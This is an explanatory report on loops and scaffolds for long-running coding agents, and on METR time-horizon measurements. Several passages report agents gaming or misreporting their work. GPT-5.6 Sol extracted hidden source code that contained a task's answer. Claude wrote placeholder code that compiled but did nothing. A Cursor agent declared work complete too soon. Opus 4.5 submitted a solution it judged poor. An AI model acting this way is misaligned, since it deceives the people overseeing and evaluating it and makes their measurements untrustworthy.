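Erosion matters to a loop mainly if it makes later rounds fail. In SlopCodeBench, erosion hardly predicted whether the agent would pass the next checkpoint's tests (a correlation of −0.02) and only weakly predicted what that checkpoint would cost (0.17). The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 for passing and 0.50 for cost. But harder problems may need longer programs, so these correlations do not show that bloated code causes failures.

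In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect more directly. They built 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python repositories. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier work. The experiment covered five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

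Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap widened from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. When the program also had to pass all the tests from earlier changes, agents succeeded 19.6% of the time starting from their own code and 33.6% starting from the developers'.

Most of the damage came from faults that were already in the program. In 68% of cases, the agent's starting code failed tests from earlier changes, and the agent finished with all tests passing in only 1.9% of those cases. One agent's program split a text into lines incorrectly, and the agent reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed that too. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

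Broken behaviour did far more harm than untidy code, and the disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier work passed all its tests. Agents then succeeded 56.6% of the time when building on their own code and 54.3% when building on the developers', a difference small enough to be due to chance. In these cases, Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of the earlier change, including its size and complexity, that made the next one more likely to fail, and found none that did.

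The agents could not see the failing tests, and nobody asked them to repair old faults. A loop that adds tests for every requirement and reruns all of them after each change should avoid much of this loss, although the experiment did not test this. Each sequence had only three changes, and they were small, typically 17 lines in the developers' version. Poor structure may take much longer to cause trouble, and none of these experiments continued until an agent could no longer extend its own code.

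## How are loops built to keep an agent working for hours or days?

An agent's context fills up long before it can finish a large program. Loops that run for hours or days therefore keep the project's state in files, where a new session with no memory of the earlier ones can read it and continue the work. These loops differ in who chooses the next task, who checks the result, and how much information a new session receives from earlier ones.

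### One round of a Ralph loop

The Ralph loop, which sends the same prompt to a coding agent again and again, is the simplest design. Before starting it, Huntley discusses the requirements with the agent at length and has it write them down as a folder of specifications. A typical round then goes like this:

1. The script starts the agent with an empty context and the usual prompt.
2. The agent reads the specifications, a to-do list in order of priority, and a file that explains how to build and run the project.
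3. It picks the most important item and searches the code to make sure that the feature doesn't already exist.
4. It writes the code and runs the tests for that part of the program.
5. If the tests pass, it updates the to-do list and commits the change, which saves it in the project's version history with a short description.
6. The agent exits, and the script starts the next round.

Huntley added several of these steps after something went wrong. When a search missed existing code, the agent wrote the same feature a second time. Claude also tended to write placeholders that compiled but did nothing useful, so Huntley forbade them in capital letters and ran extra rounds to find the ones that remained. He has the agent write down why each test matters, because it won't have that reasoning in a later session, when it may have to decide whether to repair or delete a failing test.

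When the to-do list runs out or goes off course, Huntley deletes it and switches to a planning prompt. Up to 500 subagents, helper agents with their own contexts, then compare the code with the specifications and write a new list.

The files preserve mistakes as well as progress. A month into building his programming language, Huntley noticed that one specification defined the same keyword for two conflicting purposes. Restarting the agent could not help, since every new session read the same faulty file. On another occasion, the list of compilation errors filled Claude's context, so he had Gemini turn it into a plan for the next rounds.

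### Restarting, continuing and summarising

Anthropic's Ralph plugin repeats the prompt when a session is about to end, so the earlier conversation stays in the context. Suppose the project files take up 20,000 tokens and each round adds 15,000. After ten rounds, the session would fill the roughly 170,000 tokens that Huntley counted as usable. Resetting the context after every round would keep it to 35,000 tokens at most, but the agent would have to reread the same 20,000 tokens each time. Huntley accepts this waste because he finds that results get worse as the context fills. With Claude 3.7, he saw quality drop at around 150,000 tokens, below the advertised limit of 200,000.

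In compaction, the scaffold replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that the same session can continue, but each summary can lose details. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, only about 35% of such details remain after ten. If an agent writes a detail to a file, it stays there until somebody changes it.

Whether compaction or resets work better depends on the model. Anthropic's engineer found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still stopped too soon as its context filled, even with compaction. The scaffold therefore used resets, with a handover file that recorded the state of the work and the next steps. The resets made the system more complicated, slower and more expensive. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem, so the engineer went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets as an example of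 how an assumption about a model can become outdated.

### Planner, builder and evaluator

The same engineer's system for building whole applications added a planner and an evaluator to the builder, the agent that writes the code. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, but leaves out most technical details because a mistake in them would spread through everything built on them. The builder then implements one feature at a time, and the evaluator, described earlier, tries out the running program.

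Before writing any code for a feature, the builder proposes what it will make and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree. One agreement, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then grades the work on depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the threshold, the feature goes back to the builder with a list of faults. The agents communicate by writing files for one another to read.

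The table adds times and costs to the earlier comparison with a single agent on a program for making retro games. The figures for those two runs come from Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*.

| Run | Model | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent | Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 | Games did not respond to the controls |
| Game maker, full system | Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 | Playable, with faulty physics and a wall too high to jump |
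| Music program, simplified system | Opus 4.6 | About 4 hours | $124 | Basic composing and mixing worked, but far from professional |

The comparison is very uneven. For $200, the engineer could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or told it to continue after it stopped. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the agents in the two runs were not trying to build the same product.

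The full system was slow and expensive, so the engineer tried to simplify it. Removing a lot at once lowered the quality and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. The new model could build coherently for more than two hours without having the work divided into separate features, so that division was no longer necessary. The engineer moved the evaluator to the end of the build and kept the planner, because without the planner the builder started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features.

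### Harness-of-Harness

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested a similar division of labour on many more tasks. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, put a loop around existing coding agents such as Codex. Each round starts the same model in three separate roles:

1. The planner reads the specification and the latest test report, chooses a few priorities, and lists the features that must keep working.
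2. The developer, which alone may change the program, carries out the plan and tests its changes as it goes.
3. The tester examines a frozen copy of the program. It counts a requirement as met only if it has evidence, such as a recording of the game responding to a key, and reports everything else as a gap.

In the paper's sample report, the tester confirms that the left and right keys move the character but finds that nothing appears on screen when the player completes the objective. The next plan is therefore to add a result screen, replay the objective to check it, and keep the movement working.

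Yan and colleagues tested three pairs of agent and model on three benchmarks. They ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, and MiniMax-M3 in Pi. In GameCraft-Bench, the agent builds a playable game from a description. FrontierSWE consists of difficult programming, optimisation and research tasks, and in ProgramBench the agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and its documentation. After three rounds, all nine combinations scored higher than the same agent working alone, with relative gains ranging from 10% to 83% and averaging 52%.

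But the agent working alone made only one development pass, while the loop made three, in addition to the planning and testing. Yan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 45 GameCraft-Bench tasks with GPT-5.5. After each pass, they told the plain agent to "Continue developing and testing the current game". This is close to a bare loop, except that the agent could run the game.

| Passes | Plain agent: score | Plain agent: tokens | Harness-of-Harness: score | Harness-of-Harness: tokens |
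|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 2.6 million | 59.7 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | 55.0 | 4.6 million | 64.8 | 5.7 million |
| 3 | 58.2 | 6.3 million | 71.5 | 8.4 million |

With the same number of passes, the relative gain on this benchmark falls from 44% to 23%. Harness-of-Harness also used a third more tokens over three passes. But extra compute does not explain its whole lead, since two of its rounds beat three plain passes with fewer tokens.

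A single round of Harness-of-Harness scored slightly higher than three plain passes and used less than half the tokens. The tester works last, so the developer had not yet received any test report. The first round's gain, almost half of the total 22 points, therefore came from the written plan and the more detailed instructions.

The later rounds did benefit from feedback. The final score fell from 71.5 to 65.2 when the researchers withheld the test reports from the planner, to 63.4 when they kept the first plan for all three rounds, and to 63.7 when the developer had to start from an empty folder each round.

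These scores come from one run per task, and GameCraft-Bench's scoring favours long development. Content and artistic presentation make up 70% of the score and core mechanics 15%, so a loop that keeps adding levels and artwork will do well. On the other two benchmarks, most of the gain with GPT-5.5 came in the first round. The average FrontierSWE reward rose from 0.31 for the plain agent to 0.50 after one round, stayed there after two, and reached 0.54 after three. Four of the 15 tasks scored zero in every round with all three models.

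Yan and colleagues continued the FrontierSWE runs with GPT-5.5 to ten rounds. The version from round 3 won 39% of its comparisons with other versions from the same experiment, and the version from round 10 won 73%. This suggests that the work kept improving, but not by how much, because a tiny improvement counts as a full win.

### Seventy rounds on one game

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol build a first-person shooter, *Fusepoint*, over several days and more than 70 rounds. The project started with an empty folder and a requirements document for a five-minute mission in which the player captures two positions and defuses a bomb in three stages. The mission had to include 18 enemies and separate endings for success and failure. The agents had a game engine, tools for finding and generating artwork, and written guidance on design and testing. People intervened only to restore network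 connections and access to the model.

By round 70, the project had recorded 81 issues, of which the agents had closed 65 and 16 were still open. The agents had also reopened 17 issues after later changes broke features that had passed their tests. The backlog grew during the first 27 rounds, as there was more of the game to test, and began to shrink only towards the end, when the agents were adding fewer features.

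The paper describes the result as a complete, playable game. Most of the evidence comes from the system's own tester, which used the same model as the developer. The supplement describes a playtest in which people rated the game on a standard questionnaire without knowing who had made it, but the results table it refers to is not in the main paper. There was also no comparison run, so the project shows that the loop could keep making changes for 70 rounds, but not how much better the game was by then than after, say, 20.

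### A C compiler in two weeks

The best documented of the large builds had much stronger outside checks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor.

Each agent ran in its own Ralph-style loop. To claim a task, it added a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version control software forced the second to choose another. No agent managed the others. Some agents had permanent jobs, such as merging duplicate code or keeping the documentation up to date.

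Carlini specified the goal in some detail. The compiler had to work without outside libraries, behave like the established compiler GCC, support several types of processor, compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and use a particular kind of internal representation. The agents could test their work against existing compiler tests and real programs.

Compiling the kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. To solve this, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in a file that Claude's compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow down the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Each agent had a different selection of files, so the agents could again work on different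 bugs.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The model generated 140 million output tokens to produce a 100,000-line compiler, or 1,400 per line of the final code. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most test suites.

The technology news site InfoQ ran the headline *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), and the "almost" is accurate. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the working environment. He watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents frequently broke old features while adding new ones, so he added an automatic check to stop them from saving such changes. He also shortened the test output to save context, and added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the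 tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running them.

The compiler was still unfinished. It relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the changes often broke something else. Further rounds had almost stopped improving the compiler, even though the tests were excellent. He had given earlier models the same project. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test collections but could not compile any large real program.

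According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over writing code.

### A browser and thousands of agents

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried a similar project on a larger scale. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system that worked on a web browser for a week without stopping and made the vast majority of the changes itself. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the system ran about 2,000 agents at once at its peak.

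*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes an early version in which planners divided the project into tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether the project was complete. The engineers changed the design several times. In notes on Lin's post, the blogger akillness reports that a version without a separate planner overloaded the agent in charge, which delegated too little and declared the work complete too soon. In the final version, workers returned their results with notes on concerns and departures from the plan. The system made about 1,000 commits an hour and tolerated a small, steady rate of errors, because requiring every commit to be correct slowed the work.

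Willison notes that browsers suit such an experiment because public test suites already exist for them. The result was still rough. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works", and Lin writes that the company never intended it for outside use.

Cursor's agents spent over three weeks moving the code for the company's own product from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The new version passed the automated tests, but the technology site The Decoder reported that it still needed a thorough human review.

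### Where people still approve the work

A loop can easily produce more changes than anyone has time to review. Dex spent an hour writing coding standards with Claude and a colleague, then ran a Ralph loop for six hours to apply them to an existing program. His team liked most of the result, but it soon conflicted with other people's changes, and the team never adopted it. He now runs one small clean-up each night.

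In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a more permanent arrangement in which a small computer starts a Claude session five times a day to look for work in eight of his projects. The session first repairs any project whose main version fails its tests, then deals with proposed changes that fail theirs, his own review comments, and open requests. When those run out, it turns ideas left over from earlier changes into new requests. Worker agents write the code, and a separate model reviews each change without seeing the worker's reasoning. The worker must keep fixing faults until the reviewer finds none.

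Holloran still makes the final decision on every change. The agents have their own account, which can propose changes but cannot approve or merge them. They request his review only after all the automated tests pass. If a decision belongs to him, they write it in a file of questions. Each proposal lists the reviewer's findings that the worker skipped, with reasons, and Holloran reads that list first.

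One run in November produced 36 proposed changes, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If he spent four hours only on reviewing, he averaged about seven minutes per change. The high acceptance rate may reflect good work, a light review or both, and he doesn't report how many faults he found later.

People have to make the decisions that define what counts as success. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, sorts a project's files into three groups. The agent may change ordinary code freely. It may only propose changes to files that affect the boundaries of the task. It may not change the approved test requests, the starting data or the scoring rules. It may add a test for a fault it has found, but it may not weaken an existing one.

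### What gives the next round something new

Much of the machinery in these systems keeps a loop running without telling the agent anything new about the work.

| Part of the loop | What it gives the next round |
|---|---|
| Context reset | Room to work |
| Compaction | A shorter version of what the session already contained |
| Memory files and version history | What earlier rounds did and wrote down |
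| New subgoals from a planner | A different part of the same specification to work on |
| Tests and reference programs | Facts about what the program does |
| Requests and complaints from users | Needs that the specification left out |

Memory still matters a great deal. In the Harness-of-Harness experiment, starting each round from an empty folder lowered the score by 7.9 points, slightly more than withholding the test reports. But a memory file is only as reliable as the agent that wrote it. Holloran's agents have collected 98 notes on past failures, including some that correct earlier notes. Two rules they had learned about unreliable tests turned out to be false.

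Subgoals lie somewhere between the two groups. A good plan can greatly improve the work, as the first round of Harness-of-Harness showed, even if it adds no facts to the specification. But once the agents have covered the specification, a planner has to stop or invent something, which may be how Ralph loops end up adding features nobody asked for. Holloran avoids this partly by adding his own new requests, often the night before a run.

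Tests have a similar limit, since they protect what a program already does but can't show what it should do next. To find that out, Kenny's loop sends the product a request that a person wrote or approved, using the same interface a customer would. The request goes to a fresh session that knows nothing about the code. The loop then checks what changed in the system, because one kind of failure is a screen that looks complete but saves nothing. The development agent fixes the largest gap, adds a permanent test for it, and sends the same request again.

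## Does a better scaffold lengthen the tasks a model can complete?

If an agent spends twelve hours retrying a failing test that an engineer could fix in an hour, it has still worked on only a one-hour task. On the tasks they complete, though, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from METR, a research nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do alone. METR's time horizons count only human working time, so a script that restarts an agent forever can make its running time unlimited without lengthening its time horizon.

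A large amount of work isn't necessarily a long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of what a loop produces overnight is also a collection of separate, shorter tasks, such as the 36 changes that Holloran's agents proposed in one run. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

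### How METR estimates a horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

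P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If h is 4 hours and β is 0.8, the agent succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h·4^(−1/β), which is about 42 minutes here.

The curve averages over tasks that differ greatly in difficulty for the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

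Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent horizons from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min | 10.3 |
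| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only five take 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, choices in the analysis have more effect on the estimates. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

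Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

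Cheating can make a horizon meaningless. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its simple ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert gives the model's horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

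*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in METR's new task suite are estimates. METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation, and its staff found none of the models' designs good enough to use.

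### What catching errors can add

As calculated earlier, an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. If the scaffold adds a check that catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the chance of a fatal error falls to 0.2% per step:

n = ln(0.5)/ln(0.998) ≈ 346

With the check, the agent can complete five times as many steps using the same model. A model that makes half as many errors would reach 138 steps without the check and 693 with it, so the gains from the two improvements multiply.

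This calculation assumes that errors are independent, every step is equally risky, repairs always work, and the check can detect every kind of error. If half of the errors are of a kind it cannot detect, and it catches 80% of the others, 0.6% of steps still end in a fatal error, and the agent reaches only 115 steps.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the constant-error model to METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, called the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 4 hours would complete 25% of 8-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well, and suggested that agents fail long tasks more often because these contain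 more subtasks, and failing any one can fail the whole task. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other sets of tasks.

METR's later figures fit a constant failure rate less well. If the rate were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the ratios in the table run from 4.3 to 10.3. The confidence intervals are wide, but every ratio is higher than predicted. Success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

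Differences between tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a 0.1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 5% chance. The agent completes 46% of tasks that take 100 steps and 30% of those that take 500. If every task had the same failure rate, a 46% completion rate at 100 steps would fall to 2% at 500. Length is not the main problem for the harder half, and checking for occasional slips may not help if the model lacks a skill the task needs.

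The failure rate can also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues found that models without reasoning made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes. A scaffold that corrects errors early, or clears them from the context, could then gain more than the factor of five.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses extensive error correction. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

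Each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained only the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next move, so earlier mistakes could not build up in the model's context. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer had k more votes than any other.

If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right move wins the vote with probability

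1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For example, with p = 0.998, taking a single answer for each move would produce about 2,100 errors over the whole puzzle. With voting and k = 3, the wrong move wins about once in 124 million moves, which gives a 99% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. Raising k by one makes errors about 500 times rarer, so the extra computation needed for reliability grows slowly with the number of steps.

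Few tasks are this easy to divide. The researchers gave the model the strategy, a short text describes the whole position, and the rule allows only one next move, so the system can count matching answers. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. In software, two correct programs rarely match word for word, and the agent often can't list the steps before it has taken some of them. MAKER is therefore good evidence that a scaffold can make a weak model extremely reliable once someone has divided the work correctly, but it provides little evidence on whether a scaffold can divide an unfamiliar project for a model that can't do so itself.

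### METR's comparison of scaffolds

If years of work on commercial coding tools had raised the limit of what a model can do, time horizons would probably be much longer with Claude Code or Codex than with METR's own scaffolds. METR tested this in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR had already measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and continues. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, where for every action one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals and choose one. METR then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, which can start subagents to search code or plan, and GPT-5 with Codex, which is a simple loop like ReAct but has a better file editor. Claude Code and Codex both have much more elaborate prompts, including instructions to keep to-do lists. METR added messages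 that told the agents how many tokens they had left, and retried requests that timed out.

METR compared the horizons using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones and recalculates the result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but Triframe's advantage was not statistically significant.

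The researcher read many of the failed runs to rule out technical faults, rescored some correct answers that the software had rejected over spaces or line breaks, and checked for cheating. Some of the remaining failures came from how the scaffold and model worked together. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor only at the last step of a four-step plan, and submitted it anyway. In other runs, it used most of its limited queries on a script that did not print the results.

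A small token budget could have limited the commercial scaffolds' results. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. Because Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code did not clearly level off within the budget, METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. In the preliminary results, the time horizon barely changed.

METR lists several other limits. The GPT-5-Codex model might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did, although the researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. The software connecting the two commercial scaffolds to the tests was still rough, and prompting agents not to give up early might have helped moderately. People also mostly check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, which METR's tasks don't allow.

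The result applies to two models, and a difference too small to detect could still be useful. METR also did not test a loop that resets the context after each item, or one with a separate tester. But earlier trials had similar results. METR saw no major improvement with Claude Code for Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Opus 4. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI named after its own Codex scaffold, had a horizon of under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. The sets of tasks were not identical, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

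### Where scaffolds make a large difference

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in 2026, using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The leaderboard records both accuracy and cost, and usually tests each model with a general scaffold and a benchmark-specific one. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues equate this saving with roughly two years of progress in models, because the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year.

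The effect of changing the scaffold varied by task. On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold that let the agent debug its own programs made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that may require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, switching to a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Most specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some used far more tokens.

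Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, after accounting for price and benchmark. This result depends on which scaffolds and models the data contain. All 18 models were close to the frontier when released, and if the data had also included models from 2020, differences between models would have explained much more of the variation. The baseline for the main comparison was a single general scaffold in which the agent acts by writing Python code, and a worse baseline would have made the alternatives look even better. Most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so it is unclear whether they would help elsewhere.

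A controlled experiment supports part of their case. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds: ReAct; a planner, actor and rater working together; and a planner followed by an executor. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted 139 questions, at two levels of difficulty, three times each. On the harder questions, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points after Starace removed runs damaged by a software fault, and 14 points with those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points.

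Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did. He ran every model with reasoning switched off to control costs, so a planning stage may have supplied some of the thinking Opus would normally do on its own. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other scaffolds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

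The gains could be larger still among older models. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, when researchers put little effort into bringing out its abilities, and 62.2% when they put in much more.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented by Vats and Golev at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found small differences in accuracy between established coding scaffolds. The study tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 programming tasks with the open scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had characteristic failures with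 both models, such as OpenCode's tendency to sit idle until time ran out.

### Why the findings differ

How much a better scaffold helps depends a good deal on the baseline. METR's ReAct already gives an agent tools, a way to see the results of its actions, and a generous budget. Replacing it with Claude Code adds a better editor, longer prompts and subagents. Going from a chatbot that can't run code to ReAct would be a much bigger change, and replacing a general scaffold that doesn't suit the task may be too. The first useful tools and prompts probably give most of the gain, after which well-made scaffolds perform similarly.

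How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. METR's programming tasks are self-contained, and an agent can do most of them with a command line. GAIA scores depend more on how the agent searches and reads files. Open-ended projects may leave more room for planning and testing, and Harness-of-Harness scored higher than the plain agent even after the same number of passes.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing cost with maximum ability. With enough tokens, a wasteful scaffold may eventually solve the same tasks as an efficient one. METR set budgets high enough that adding more barely changed the result, so it mostly measured maximum ability. Gundlach and colleagues measured accuracy at a given price, which wasted tokens affect heavily.

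A cheaper scaffold can still extend what an agent achieves if an outside check can recognise success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of solving a task and the lower cost lets the budget cover 40 independent attempts, at least one will succeed 98.5% of the time. But extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the task. *Feedback Friction* similarly found that models remained below the target even with accurate feedback.

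METR's curve gives a rough way to compare gains in accuracy with gains in time horizon. Dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure gives the odds, which equal (h/t)^β. If a scaffold raises the odds on tasks of the same length, the horizon grows by

h′/h = (new odds / old odds)^(1/β)

With β = 0.8, raising the success rate from 50% to 58% makes the horizon 1.5 times as long. The largest gain that Vats and Golev found was also eight points. The increase from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified makes the horizon 4.5 times as long. In METR's earlier data, horizons doubled about every 129 days, so these gains equal about two and a half months and nine months of progress, respectively. These are rough estimates because the conversion assumes that tasks on other benchmarks behave like METR's.

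By that measure, a much better scaffold can help considerably, but newer models have helped more. METR uses ReAct and Triframe for most of its measurements, yet its figures for task length rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

### Unlocking, absorbing and developing together

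On one view, a scaffold releases ability that the model already has. The jump on SWE-bench Verified required no new model. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that some improvements made after training, including scaffolds, helped as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute would. METR's work with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also hints at unused ability. When METR took the best result on each task from any of its agents, the hypothetical combined agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. A scaffold that always chose the best agent for each task would come close to that. But METR picked the best results after seeing them, which favours lucky runs. It doubts that anyone could build such an agent if it had only one attempt per task.

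Others expect new models to absorb what scaffolds used to do. The clearest example is the Anthropic engineer's application builder, where newer Claude models made the context resets unnecessary, and later the division into features. Reasoning models also plan and check their work within a single output, which earlier scaffolds had to prompt models to do. This would explain why METR's simple loop did about as well as Claude Code. But the engineer kept the planner and evaluator for harder work, so as models improve, scaffolds may still help, but on more difficult tasks. Gundlach and colleagues consider that future models might design their own tools as they need them, but expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so.

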